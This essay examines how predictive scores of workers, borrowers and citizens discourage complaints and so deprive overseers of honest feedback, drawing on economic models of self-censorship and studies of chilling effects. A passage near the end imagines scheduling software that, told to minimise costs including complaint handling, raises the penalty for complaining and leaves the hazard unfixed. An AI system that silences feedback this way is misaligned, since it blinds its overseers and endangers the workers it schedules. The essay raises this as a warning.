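# Predictive scoring of people and the loss of honest feedback to automated systems

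## What scores are and why overseers depend on complaints

A predictive score is a number or category, computed from data about a person, that predicts or grades the person's behaviour and affects how others treat them. Employers, lenders, landlords, platforms and public agencies use scores to decide whom to hire, what to charge, whom to serve and whom to investigate. Suppose a warehouse's scheduling software ranks the staff each month by a reliability score and gives the people near the top the hours they asked for. One worker sees that the software keeps sending two people to unload trailers that need four, and that a load will eventually fall on someone. The company has a form for reporting hazards, but the worker doesn't fill it in because they believe that filing it will lower the score that sets next month's shifts.

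The belief may be mistaken, but either way the site manager hears nothing and the schedules still look efficient. The manager is the overseer, the person or body responsible for noticing and correcting faults in an automated system. The fault here is a misalignment, which means that the system pursues something other than what its overseers intend. In this case, it puts low labour costs ahead of safety. The hazard form is a feedback channel, which is any route by which people tell an overseer that something is wrong.

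### How a score is made

Developers start from past records, which for the warehouse might be two years of attendance, scanning speed, shift swaps and messages to the personnel department. They then choose an outcome to predict, such as missing a shift in the next thirty days, and fit a model. The model is a formula whose weights they adjust until its results match, as closely as possible, which past workers missed shifts. For a current worker with recorded facts x, the model gives an estimate p(x) of the probability of a missed shift. The score can be that estimate rescaled, such as 100 × (1 − p(x)), which gives a worker with an estimated 8 per cent chance of missing a shift a score of 92.

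Someone must then set a rule for turning the score into a decision. The rule can be a threshold, which excludes everyone below a set value, or a ranking, which gives whatever is scarce to the highest scorers first. Under a ranking, a worker whose own score stays the same can lose shifts because colleagues' scores rose.

Credit scoring is the oldest large example. Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised its three-digit score in 1956, and FICO scores run from 300 to 850. *The Scored Society*, by the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014), describes how the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced a minimum score of 660 for prime loans in 1995. Borrowers below that line got "subprime" offers. Citron and Pasquale stress that such scores depend heavily on human choices, since engineers assemble the data, set the parameters and build the decision trees. They cite a study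 of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart across the three main credit bureaus. They read the gap as a sign of arbitrariness. Some of it could also come from bureaus holding different records on the same person, but a borrower near 660 is affected either way.

Monitoring is the continuous electronic recording of what people do, whether or not anyone computes a score from it. A scanner that logs every parcel monitors the worker who holds it. A score is a forecast about that worker, computed from the log, with a consequence attached. Scores can also cover traits that nobody has recorded about a person. In *Social Cooling*, a talk of December 2017, the Dutch technology critic Tijmen Schep gave the example of a data broker that knows which users of an app have diabetes and what those users like on Facebook. If they like gangster rap and pottery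 more often than other people do, the broker can mark anyone else with those tastes as a likely diabetic. Schep called the method "highly unscientific" and described the results as opinions about people, which those people never supplied and cannot easily inspect.

### What usage figures and accuracy tests miss

Overseers like usage figures and accuracy tests partly because neither requires anyone to speak up. But neither measure detects the fault at the warehouse.

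Usage figures count who keeps coming back. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article revisiting his 1970 book of the same name, the economist Albert Hirschman (1980) distinguished between voice, which is complaining to a failing organisation, and exit, which is leaving it. Usage figures reflect only exit, and not always that. Hirschman pointed out that if customers move back and forth between several equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so its total doesn't fall. Usage figures would likewise stay flat if warehouse staff moved between employers with similar software, and would be flatter still if staff had no other job to go to.

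An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with what later happened, usually on records that the developers held back from the fitting. It checks only the outcome they chose. A model that predicts missed shifts can be right nearly every time while the trailers stay understaffed. A fault in the score can also affect the recorded outcomes. Citron and Pasquale describe how this could happen in lending. If discrimination lowers some people's scores, those people will find it harder to pay their bills. Their late payments then enter the data as neutral facts about creditworthiness, and the score appears to have been right. Citron and Pasquale do not measure this effect, but the possibility means that a good test result cannot rule out a faulty score. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

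People who are scored often know things the scores leave out. They can report these in several forms, and an overseer can learn much more from some forms than from others.

| Form of feedback | What an overseer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What went wrong and how, including faults that nobody had thought to measure | Everything known to people who keep quiet |
| Appeal | That one decision may be wrong, with facts to check it against | Errors in a person's favour, which few people contest |
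| Rating | Roughly how satisfied many people are, in a form that allows comparison | The cause of a low mark |
| Override | That someone with authority judged an output wrong in a live case | The reason, unless the person records it |
| Safety report | A hazard, sometimes before it injures anyone | Near misses that leave no trace |
| Departure | That someone left | Why they left, and who would have left if they could |

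### Voice, exit and false contentment

Hirschman thought voice mattered most where suppliers do not yet know how to provide a service well. His example was day care for young children, which people wanted before anyone had clear standards of quality. He argued that the main need there is to educate the producer, more than to protect the consumer, and that voice does this better because it is "rich and detailed" while exit conveys no detail. The makers of new automated systems are often in the same position as those suppliers. Whoever wrote the scheduling software, for example, may know very little about unloading trailers, despite knowing a great deal about filling shifts.

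Hirschman also expected danger to prompt voice. Buyers who dislike a car's styling go elsewhere, but safety problems make them protest, because acting for the public good can feel like a reward in itself. By that reasoning, workers should report the hazard in the warehouse. But Hirschman assumed that voice took only time, effort and perhaps money. A score can add a penalty that falls on the complainant alone, while everyone on the loading dock shares the benefit. Even without a penalty, people hold back when the benefit is shared. In his account, much apparent apathy is strong interest combined with the hope that somebody else will take the trouble. An empty complaints inbox could therefore mean that workers are content, that they are afraid, or that each is waiting for another to go first.

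Some people go further than silence and profess a satisfaction they do not feel. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification: stating in public a preference that differs from the one held in private. The private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that maximises

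R(y) + N(y | x).

People deciding what view to express weigh the reward or punishment for being known to hold it against the value of being honest, which shrinks as the stated view moves away from their private one. They leave out the merits of the outcome itself, because one person's public stance hardly affects it. A worker who ticks "satisfied with my schedule" on a staff survey for the sake of next month's shifts is putting the reward ahead of honesty. This false answer is worse for the overseer than a blank form because it counts as evidence that the schedule is fine.

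The rewards for taking a side also grow with the number of people already on it, so hidden opposition can surface very suddenly. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran described this as safety in numbers, since the first critic cannot know whether there will be a second. His main historical case is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini himself told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran picked revolutions that took everyone by surprise, so his cases show that public support can be badly misleading, but not how often.

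There is some evidence that people do the same when far less is at stake. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, of whom 88 per cent said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. The figure counts anyone who had done this even once, so it is weak evidence of a habit, but it does suggest that grades and social standing can be enough to change what people say.

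Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, looked at the problem from the ruler's side in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). A ruler can command praise but cannot tell whether it is sincere. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero. Greek cities sent Nero their prizes for lyre playing, and when some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly, he announced that the Greeks really listened to music. The dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell the ruler, who then has more reason to feel insecure. A manager whose software controls everyone's hours has a milder version of this problem.

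Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's argument into a formal model and found that the conclusion holds only in part. Let p be the chance, before anyone speaks, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives signs of support. An unpopular one still receives them with probability q, which rises with repression. After seeing support, the ruler should put the chance of being popular at

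p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p at one half and q at 0.1, public support raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 91 per cent. If q is 0.9 instead, support raises it to only 53 per cent, so the cheering is almost no evidence of popularity. The same arithmetic applies to a staff survey, with "the schedule is safe" in place of "the ruler is popular".

In the model, repression also directly makes security forces easier to deploy. A very repressive ruler deploys them whether or not there is a threat, and survives. A ruler who represses little can trust that the support is real, and so can the opposition, which therefore does not attack. At intermediate levels of repression the ruler can be in danger, but only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. Such a ruler bets that the support is real and is sometimes wrong, as Nicolae Ceauşescu was in Bucharest in late 1989, when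 a crowd that his own officials had assembled jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

So ignorance does not always endanger a ruler. This is limited comfort to an overseer, because Gehlbach and colleagues measure whether a ruler stays in power, not how well the ruler uses it. Troops can protect a dictator from the consequences of being badly informed, but the people unloading the trailers have no comparable protection. The model also assumes, following Wintrobe, that fear reduces information, and it works out the consequences of that premise without testing it.

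### Where the worry about scores came from

These theories predate most automated scoring of people. In 2014, Citron and Pasquale brought together several concerns about scores and objected mainly to their secrecy. Credit bureaus guard their formulas as trade secrets, so neither regulators nor the people scored can check them, and borrowers cannot find out which actions will lower their scores. Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems and individuals to have a real chance to challenge the results.

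Citron and Pasquale's article describes one case in which a credit score apparently fell because someone asked a question. In 2010 a campaign called "Show Me the Note" urged American homeowners to make the companies collecting their mortgage payments prove their legal right to the money. One homeowner who did so allegedly took a "40 point hit" to his credit score. The case came from a blog post, and the article does not establish why the score fell. They concede that any single story may be an outlier, but call this one the tip of an iceberg and point to two decades of mounting complaints about credit scoring. Those complaints concern scoring in general, not penalties for speaking up, and if anything they show that many people were still willing to complain. The secrecy of scoring matters more to the argument than the anecdote, because borrowers who cannot learn whether asking questions lowers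 their score have some reason to ask fewer of them.

Schep used the term "social cooling" for the way scoring makes people hold back, and promoted it in 2017 in talks and on a website, Social Cooling. The term deliberately echoes global warming, because he thought data would lead to social cooling as oil had led to global warming. In his account, brokers turn personal data into thousands of scores, people realise that the scores affect their chances of a job or a loan, and they change their behaviour to score better. On the website he lists the long-term results as conformity, aversion to risk and a "social rigidity" in which people lose both the ability and the will to protest against injustice.

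The evidence he offered is much thinner than the claim, and most of it is not about scores:

- After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, people looked up terrorism and similar subjects less often on Wikipedia and Google. This is research on a large scale, but what people feared was an intelligence agency.
- A student told the *New York Times* that she and her friends were reserved at events like spring break, so as not to have to defend themselves later. Schep took her worry to be about photographs on Facebook. In the abstract of another of his 2017 talks, which InfoconDB's *Social Cooling* preserves, this has become a general observation that students are "not partying as hard".
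- New York began scoring doctors by their patients' deaths, and in Schep's account those who took on the hardest cases came out worst. Here there is a real score with a real perverse incentive, but it discouraged difficult operations and not speech.
- A woman who had tweeted something negative about the US tax authority deleted it when she learned that the authority might use data profiles to choose whom to audit.

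The deleted tweet is the only example of someone taking back a criticism for fear of a score, and it comes from one conversation that Schep recalled on stage. When he asked his audience who had ever hesitated to click on a link in case somebody remembered it, nearly everyone recognised the feeling, but people who attend a talk on digital surveillance are not a representative sample. He writes on his website that every adult in China was getting a government score, but the only working Chinese score he described in the talk, Sesame Credit, was voluntary.

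Schep called social cooling a way of framing the issue and agreed that it was "alarmist". In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022) still described the empirical work on surveillance and chilling effects as limited. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action for fear of what may follow if someone observes it.

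## How a score makes it costly to complain

A score can discourage complaints only if people expect complaining to lower it. They can be right to expect this, because a complaint can lower a score in at least four ways, only one of which requires someone to decide in advance that critics should do worse.

### From a complaint to a lower score

A score deters complaints most directly when it counts them as an input. The developers of the warehouse's reliability score had records of messages to the personnel department and could subtract two points for each grievance. Some authorities appear to have done something similar deliberately. *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2020) cites research by Dai on two local schemes in China as evidence that officials there feel free to use low scores to deter residents from complaining online, petitioning or protesting.

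A complaint can also lower a worker's score because complainers, as a group, are more likely to do something the employer wants to avoid. Suppose a company fits a model to predict who will quit within a year, using records of 1,000 workers, in which 30 of the 100 who had complained quit, as did 90 of the 900 who had not. If the model's only input is whether a worker complained, its best-fitting estimates are the two groups' quitting rates, 30 per cent and 10 per cent. A score of 100 × (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of quitting, then gives complainers 70 and everyone else 90, though nobody meant to punish complainers. Most of the complainers in the records stayed, but the next worker to complain will get the lower score even if they have no thought of leaving. A lender who predicts defaults, or a landlord who predicts lawsuits, could mark down complainers in the same way.

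An accuracy test would not expose this, because complainers in these records really did quit more often. But that does not mean complaining made them quit. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 workers unload trailers and that all 100 complaints came from them. Thirty of those complainers quit, as before, and so did 40 of the 100 trailer workers who did not complain. In the rest of the warehouse, 50 of 800 quit. The totals are the same, but among workers doing the dangerous job, those who complained were less likely to quit, perhaps because some of them got a change by asking for it. A model that also had each worker's job would give the trailer workers who complained a score of 70 and those who did not a score of 60. Whether complaining lowers a worker's score can therefore depend on which other facts the developers happened to include, and workers rarely know which ones they did.

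The penalty can also reinforce itself. If a score of 70 leads to worse shifts, and worse shifts make more people quit, the quit rate among complainers will be even higher in next year's records. Citron and Pasquale feared the same loop in lending, with late payments in place of complaints.

Sometimes the person being complained about also rates the complainer. A worker might report the shift supervisor who gives them monthly conduct marks, and drivers and passengers on gig platforms rate each other. If the worker has 20 marks averaging 4.8 out of 5, a single 1 lowers the average to 4.62. A mark given in revenge looks the same in the data as a mark given for bad work, so even an honest developer may include it in the score. This risk can deter a complaint even if the supervisor would not retaliate, because the worker has to decide whether to complain before finding out.

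Avoiding the complaints form may not be enough, because a system can also infer discontent from messages or contacts. If people who later quit had written to the personnel department more often, or had exchanged more messages with known complainers, a model fitted to those records will lower the scores of others who do the same. It could still mark complainers down in this way even if its developers deleted the complaints field. Tirole notes that Facebook obtained a patent in 2012 for a way of scoring people by their contacts, which could assess a person's credit using the credit scores of their social network. The patent did not concern complaints, and it does not show that Facebook ever used the method. But to protect their score, a worker who suspected that their employer was tracking their contacts would have to leave the form blank and also say less to the colleagues who could confirm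 that the trailers need four people.

The Chinese schemes Dai describes are evidence of deliberate penalties. The other three routes are plausible given how developers fit models and collect ratings, but that doesn't show how common they are.

### When speaking up is worth the penalty

A person deciding whether to complain has to weigh a possible penalty against the discomfort of keeping quiet. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of that choice, with a large population and a single authority, which can be a government, an employer or a platform. Each person has a level of desired dissent d, from 0 to 1, and chooses a level of expressed dissent a, which cannot exceed d. In the warehouse, d could stand for how serious a worker thinks the hazard is, and a for how serious they make it sound. Self-censorship, or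 saying less than one wants to in order to avoid a penalty, is the difference between d and a.

Four other quantities determine the choice:

- Boldness, b, is how much a person values speaking as they wish compared with avoiding punishment.
- Tolerance, t, is the level of dissent up to which the authority punishes nobody.
- Surveillance, v, is the chance that the authority notices even the mildest act. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the full chance of notice is v + (1 − v)a.
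- Severity, s, sets the size of the penalty.

A person's payoff is b(1 − d + a), minus any penalty. Anyone whose desired dissent is at or below t can express all of it safely. Everyone else's behavior depends on the punishment rule.

Under uniform punishment, every breach that the authority notices costs the same amount, s. Daymude and colleagues give the example of a government that restricts press access for any reporter it regards as antagonistic. A score that shut out anyone with a complaint on file would work the same way. Once a person is over the limit, each further step changes their payoff by a constant amount, so the best choice is always either to hold back to t or to speak in full. Speaking in full is better when

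b(d − t) > s(v + (1 − v)d).

The left side is what the person loses by holding back, and the right side is the penalty they should expect for not doing so. Collecting the terms in d gives the threshold

d > (bt + vs) / (b − (1 − v)s),

provided that b is greater than (1 − v)s. With b = 2, t = 0.1 and s = 1, the threshold is 0.47 when v is 0.5. A worker with a grievance of 0.5 will then voice all of it. If v rises to 1, so that the authority notices everything, the threshold rises to 0.60 and the same worker drops back to 0.1.

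Desired dissent cannot exceed 1, so people can speak in full only if the threshold is below 1, which requires b > s/(1 − t). With the same severity and tolerance, people whose boldness is below about 1.11 keep their dissent to the tolerated limit however serious their grievance is, and weaker surveillance does not change that.

Under proportional punishment, the penalty is s(a − t), so it grows with the offence, as a speeding fine does. A score that lost more points for more serious accusations would follow this rule. Stronger dissent now raises both the chance of notice and the size of the penalty, which makes the expected penalty

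s(a − t)(v + (1 − v)a).

A person does best to raise a until a little more candour costs exactly as much as it is worth to them, which happens when

b = s[v + (1 − v)(2a − t)].

Solving for a gives a cap on what people will say:

a = ½ [t + (b − vs) / ((1 − v)s)].

People with grievances above t but below the cap voice them in full and accept the risk. People with larger grievances stop at the cap, or fall back to t if the formula gives less than t. With b = 3, t = 0.1, s = 4 and v = 0.5, the cap is 0.3. Workers with grievances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 all file a complaint of 0.3, so the overseer hears about a serious fault in the same terms as a mild one. The number of complaints may look healthy, but an overseer who ranked them by seriousness would still put the trailers in the wrong place.

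Stronger surveillance reduces candour under both rules, as seen in the values below. The two columns use different levels of boldness and severity, so they are not comparable.

| Surveillance v | Uniform punishment: grievance above which people speak in full (b = 2, t = 0.1, s = 1) | Proportional punishment: strongest complaint anyone makes (b = 3, t = 0.1, s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
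| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

People rarely know the real values of t, v and s, but Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas hold if each person uses their own estimates, even wrong ones. In the uniform case with b = 2, t = 0.1 and v = 0.5, if the true severity is 1, anyone with a grievance above 0.47 should speak. But a worker who believes the severity is 1.8 has a threshold of 1 and will never complain in full about anything. The warehouse worker who thinks that reporting a hazard will lose them next month's shifts is in this position, whether or not the software counts hazard reports.

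### How an authority arrives at silence

Daymude and colleagues also assumed that the authority wants to minimize expressed dissent and to punish as little as possible. It can always achieve both by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a penalty so severe that even the boldest people with the strongest grievances keep quiet. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to punish anyone. An inspector who visited a workplace run this way to look for people who had lost shifts after complaining would find none, because nobody would have complained.

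A real authority does not know how bold people are and could rarely introduce such a policy overnight. So Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings. In each round, which represents days or weeks, it makes a small random change to its tolerance, severity or surveillance, and keeps the change unless the combined cost of dissent and punishment rises.

In the run described in most detail, the population had 100,000 people, with an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2, and the authority punished every breach equally. It began with low tolerance but little surveillance or severity to enforce it, and everyone said what they wanted. Punishing nearly everyone would have been too great a burden, so the authority became more lenient, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent. It then lowered its tolerance a little at a time while surveillance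 and severity rose. People with strong grievances gave up a small amount of dissent to stay within the limit, and then a little more each time the limit fell. The boldest held out, which caused a spike in punishment around round 750, but rising severity gradually silenced them too. By round 5,000 there was almost no dissent left.

Bolder populations did much better. When Daymude and colleagues raised average boldness to 8, the authority never found a way to suppress dissent in the full 5,000 rounds and kept tolerating nearly all of it. They then ran 50 trials for each of many combinations of average boldness and desired dissent. Under proportional punishment, the outcome depended on whether average boldness was above or below about 1.2. Under uniform punishment, the change was more gradual, but the time a population could hold out grew faster than its boldness.

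Punishing everyone who speaks out takes many resources while many people are still speaking, and few once most have stopped. In Nautilus' *When Do People Speak Out Against Tyranny*, Forrest says that a population's willingness to speak out early has "an outsized effect" on how long suppression takes. Daymude and colleagues give two real cases of early protest, in which a public backlash delayed China's Green Dam filtering software in 2009 and, more recently, Microsoft's Recall feature in Windows 11. Both later came back in modified form. These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it, since the protesters were objecting to a product and risked little. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026), the researchers have no data to test the model, because nobody can observe what people would have said without an authority. They also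 left out people who support the authority.

The encouraging result about boldness may not apply to scores, because it depends on punishment also harming the authority. In the simulation, the authority loses as much from each penalty as the person it punishes. An employer whose software lowers a complainer's score loses almost nothing, and if the score feeds a ranking, another worker gets the shifts that the complainer loses. Without that loss, an authority that dislikes dissent never has a reason to reject a harsher penalty, however many people complain in the early rounds. Complainers could still harm the authority in other ways, such as by quitting or suing, but the model does not include these.

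The simulated people also decide independently of one another, and their boldness never changes. Penney's (2022) theory of chilling effects as social conformity suggests that people may follow those around them. Daymude and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to add such influence by letting each person's boldness or desired dissent move towards the average among their neighbours. Very bold people with strong grievances are rare in the simulated population, so they nearly always moved towards the quieter majority. They could draw the majority towards them only if they were far better connected than everyone else.

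### Mixing dissent with reliability

Daymude and colleagues assume the penalty exists. Tirole asked how an authority could discourage dissent without fines or prisons, and answered that it could make dissenters look unreliable to other people. He calls *Digital Dystopia* "an exercise in (social) science fiction" and does not claim that scoring has brought any society to this point.

In his model, each person chooses whether to treat other people well, which leaves the person worse off by c and the others better off by e, and whether to comply with the state. People want a reputation for being reliable, and those who deal with them care about their reliability but not their politics. If the state publishes the two kinds of conduct separately, people who dislike complying do not comply, without harming their reputations.

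Now suppose that the state publishes a single score, which is good only for people who both treat others well and comply. Tirole calls this bundling. Let m be how much a person cares about the good they do, R the value to them of being thought reliable, and k their distaste for complying. Someone with a positive k will do both things if

me − c + R ≥ k.

If e and c both equal 1, R equals 0.5 and m equals 0.8, the left side is 0.3. A person with a distaste of 0.2 complies because being thought unreliable would be worse, while a person with a distaste of 0.4 refuses. The second person, having lost any chance of a good score, also stops treating others well, because the satisfaction alone doesn't outweigh the burden.

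So bundling reduces dissent but also makes some people behave worse towards each other. A bad score also carries less stigma, because it may mean only that someone is a dissenter, which further weakens the incentive to behave well. Tirole finds that a state will accept these losses only if it cares enough about compliance. The published version, Tirole (2021), adds that the method works best on a public that is already politically docile. Where many people would refuse to comply whatever the consequences, bundling makes them behave worse without making them comply.

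Companies can bundle as well. Tirole's example is Booking.com, whose default ranking of hotels depends on both guests' ratings and whether a hotel pays Booking.com's fees on time. Guests have little interest in the fees, but a hotel that pays late becomes harder for them to find. An employer could do the same with complaints by letting them lower a "reliability" score that other employers consult. Those employers would turn down someone who had complained, believing that the person was often late for work.

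Bundling deters dissent much more among strangers than among people who know each other. A neighbour or long-standing colleague has seen whether someone is reliable and doesn't need a score to judge them, so a dissenter can ignore it. A stranger has only the score to go on. Tirole allows that the score regains some influence when even close associates see each other's conduct imperfectly, or when dissenters really do tend to be less reliable. At work, first-hand knowledge seems to protect a dissenter only if the person who has it also makes the decisions. A site manager may know that the worker who complained is the best on the loading dock, but this doesn't help the worker if software assigns the shifts.

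Competition can undo bundling altogether. If private firms could collect the same data, they would sell scores that left politics out, because their customers would want them. Everyone would then use the private scores and ignore the official one. A state that wants to bundle must therefore keep rival scores off the market. Tirole points out that China had not given its private credit-scoring systems permanent licences, which is consistent with his argument, but he says he does not know whether this was the reason. Rivals would help a complaining worker only if they had their own evidence of the worker's reliability. A rival that bought its data from the employer would reproduce the penalty for complaining.

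Tirole also considers scores that penalize people for associating with dissenters. People with good scores then avoid dissenters, who lose their friends as well as their reputations. This matters when a system infers discontent from a person's contacts, because a worker who wants to report a hazard often needs a colleague to back them up. Tirole shows that penalizing association can also backfire. The same conditions can support a society in which nobody dissents or one in which everybody does, because once everyone dissents, a person can keep a good score only by living in isolation. As in Kuran's account of revolutions, whether a person dares to dissent depends on how many others they expect to join them.

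Tirole also sees benefits in scoring. People who deal only with strangers have little reputation to protect, and a public score gives them a reason to behave well. He concludes that a score that covers only how people treat others raises welfare if the benefit to others is large or if most dealings are between strangers. It lowers welfare if the benefit is small and people already know each other, because they then put too much effort into looking good. His example is wishing a happy birthday to Facebook friends one hardly knows. Even a bundled score can be better for everyone than no score if strangers would otherwise treat each other badly enough. He expects governments to stress this benefit when they introduce a bundled score.

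A score can also discourage useful conduct by leaving it out. Tirole shows that when a score covers only some activities, people behave better in those and worse in the rest, and that covering more activities can reduce the total good they do. Hazard reporting is often left out. If the warehouse scores attendance and scanning speed but gives no credit for hazard reports, workers have a reason to spend their time scanning, even if they are sure a report would never count against them.

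### Hidden rules and overseers who want complaints

Tirole's argument requires people to know how the state calculates the score. If officials set scores after the fact and dislike dissenters, they will mark dissenters down however reliable they are. The scores then carry no information about reliability, so nobody consults them and a bad score does no harm. Tirole proves that this can happen when the formula is hidden, but not that it must. In *Privacy and the Control of Citizens*, his slides for a lecture in Kyiv, Tirole (2022) put it more strongly and called public awareness of the method "essential". The score's components must stay hidden, however, because anyone who could see the reliability part on its own would have no use for the total.

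Schep, however, expected social cooling even where the rules are hidden. He described the Chinese government as open about what it was building, and Western data brokers as invisible to the people they score.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different penalties. In Tirole's main model the only penalty is a loss of reputation, so it disappears if nobody trusts the score. A score that sets shifts, pay or insurance premiums harms people whether or not anyone trusts it. The online appendix to Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* adds an economic penalty of this kind, which he says Chinese pilot schemes already impose. People then comply whenever the penalty exceeds their distaste for complying, even if the state publishes their politics and their reliability separately. Tirole still assumes there that people know the rules. If they don't, Daymude and colleagues' result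 on estimates applies, and people act on the penalty they believe in. Hidden rules will therefore silence people who suspect the worst, such as the woman in Schep's talk who deleted her tweet about the tax authority, but won't affect people who have never heard of the score or who assume that it ignores complaints.

This complicates the case for openness. If an employer published a formula that deducted points for complaints, it would reassure nobody, and workers who had been complaining freely would learn of the penalty. Publishing a formula with no such penalty could help, but only if workers believed it and complaints did not lower their scores in some other way, such as through a supervisor's marks.

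A larger difficulty in applying the model by Daymude and colleagues to overseers is that its authority dislikes dissent. An overseer who is looking for faults wants complaints, and would count the silence at the end of the simulation as a failure. The half of the model that describes individuals still applies, because people respond to the penalty they expect, whatever the motives behind it. A site manager can sincerely ask for hazard reports while the software's score makes workers afraid to file them. However, the payoff has no term for whether a complaint achieves anything, so the model omits the reason to speak that workers have when they expect the manager to fix the trailers.

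The half that describes the authority applies only where something in the organisation treats complaints as a cost. This can happen without the overseer wanting it. Suppose the company lets its software adjust schedules and the weights in the reliability score, and tells it to minimise total costs, including staff time spent handling complaints. Much like the simulated authority, the software then tries changes and keeps those that lower the total. Sending four people to the trailers would reduce complaints but add to the wage bill. Giving complaints more weight in the score would also reduce them, without adding any cost that the software measures.

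## What happens when people learn they are watched

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the law professor Daniel Solove on why it is hard to prove that fear has silenced anyone. Anyone could claim that surveillance had silenced them if courts accepted people's word for it, but when courts demand proof, often nobody could produce it. The US Supreme Court turned away challenges to government surveillance in 1972 and 2013, and in the second case called the feared effects "too speculative".

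Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013 gave researchers a better test because many more people learned about government surveillance without a sudden increase in the surveillance itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) had already been collecting data from Microsoft, Google and other firms for years.

### Reading and searching after June 2013

Penney, a legal scholar, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched the terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Their average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the Snowden leaks to 2.25 million afterwards.

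A comparison of averages ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney also fitted the equation

V = β₀ + β₁t + β₂A + β₃m + error.

Here V is the number of views in month t, A is 0 before the leaks and 1 after them, and m is the number of months since. β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden change when the leaks came out, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward.

With all 48 articles included, views immediately dropped by more than 30 per cent of the May figure, and the trend did not change significantly. But fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014 distorted the results by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and a gain of 41,421 views a month turned into a loss of 26,092. Leaving the article out is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends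 on doing so, whereas the sudden drop appears either way.

Penney narrowed the set to the 30 articles that raters had found most sensitive and compared them with other articles to see whether readers were avoiding the topic of terrorism in particular.

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | No |
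| 34 on infrastructure | −2% | No |
| All in English | −15% | Yes |

Penney subtracted the general 15 per cent fall and treated the remaining 11 points as consistent with a chilling effect. In this analysis, traffic to the security articles, the closest match in subject, fell only 7 points less than traffic to the terrorism articles. When he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the falls became 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security articles, a gap of 18 points. Traffic to the terrorism articles fell further in both analyses, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model.

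The privacy advocate Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker looked at searches. Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, collected weekly Google figures for 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners, for the whole of 2013. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some were merely embarrassing, and 50 were the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government, with a friend and so on. Marthews and Tucker then estimated

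search volume = β(S × P) + γ + θ + δ + error,

where S is a term's sensitivity and P is 1 after the leaks and 0 before. The other three quantities absorb the usual popularity of each term, the usual level in each country and anything that affected all searches in a given week. That leaves β to show whether sensitive terms fell relative to the rest.

After the Snowden leaks, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on an index where the average term scored 13, and by about 3 points in the United States. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell slightly abroad but not in the United States. Marthews and Tucker found no such change around the same date in 2012, so the season does not explain the drop. The American result also held when they used only the five weeks on either side of the leaks. Their check on news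 coverage is weaker, because they counted stories about Snowden and the NSA rather than about the subjects of the searches.

The drop could also reflect a change of interest. In April 2013, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, which gave many people a reason to look up terrorism shortly before the leaks. Their interest would probably have faded by June even without the leaks. Comparisons with infrastructure articles and with 2012 cannot show whether this happened. The ten-week window helps somewhat because it starts more than two weeks after the bombing, and a fading news story would not easily explain why Penney's trend was still downward a year later.

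Some people may also have switched to other search engines. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose after the leaks, but by the end of 2013 it had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic. Even so, the people who switched were probably those with the most sensitive searches.

### Voicing a minority opinion

An experiment that assigns people at random can rule out changes in the news as an explanation. In January 2015 the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff surveyed 255 American adults and showed 121 of them, three times, a notice that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Everyone then saw the same fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq and said how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post. Stoycheff also asked what they thought of the airstrikes and what they believed most Americans thought, and used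 the difference to measure how outnumbered each person felt.

The notice had no effect by itself, even on people who felt outnumbered. A pattern appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether participants thought surveillance was justified. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that supporters of surveillance, and to a lesser degree people who tolerated it, spoke up less under surveillance when they were in the minority and more when they were in the majority.

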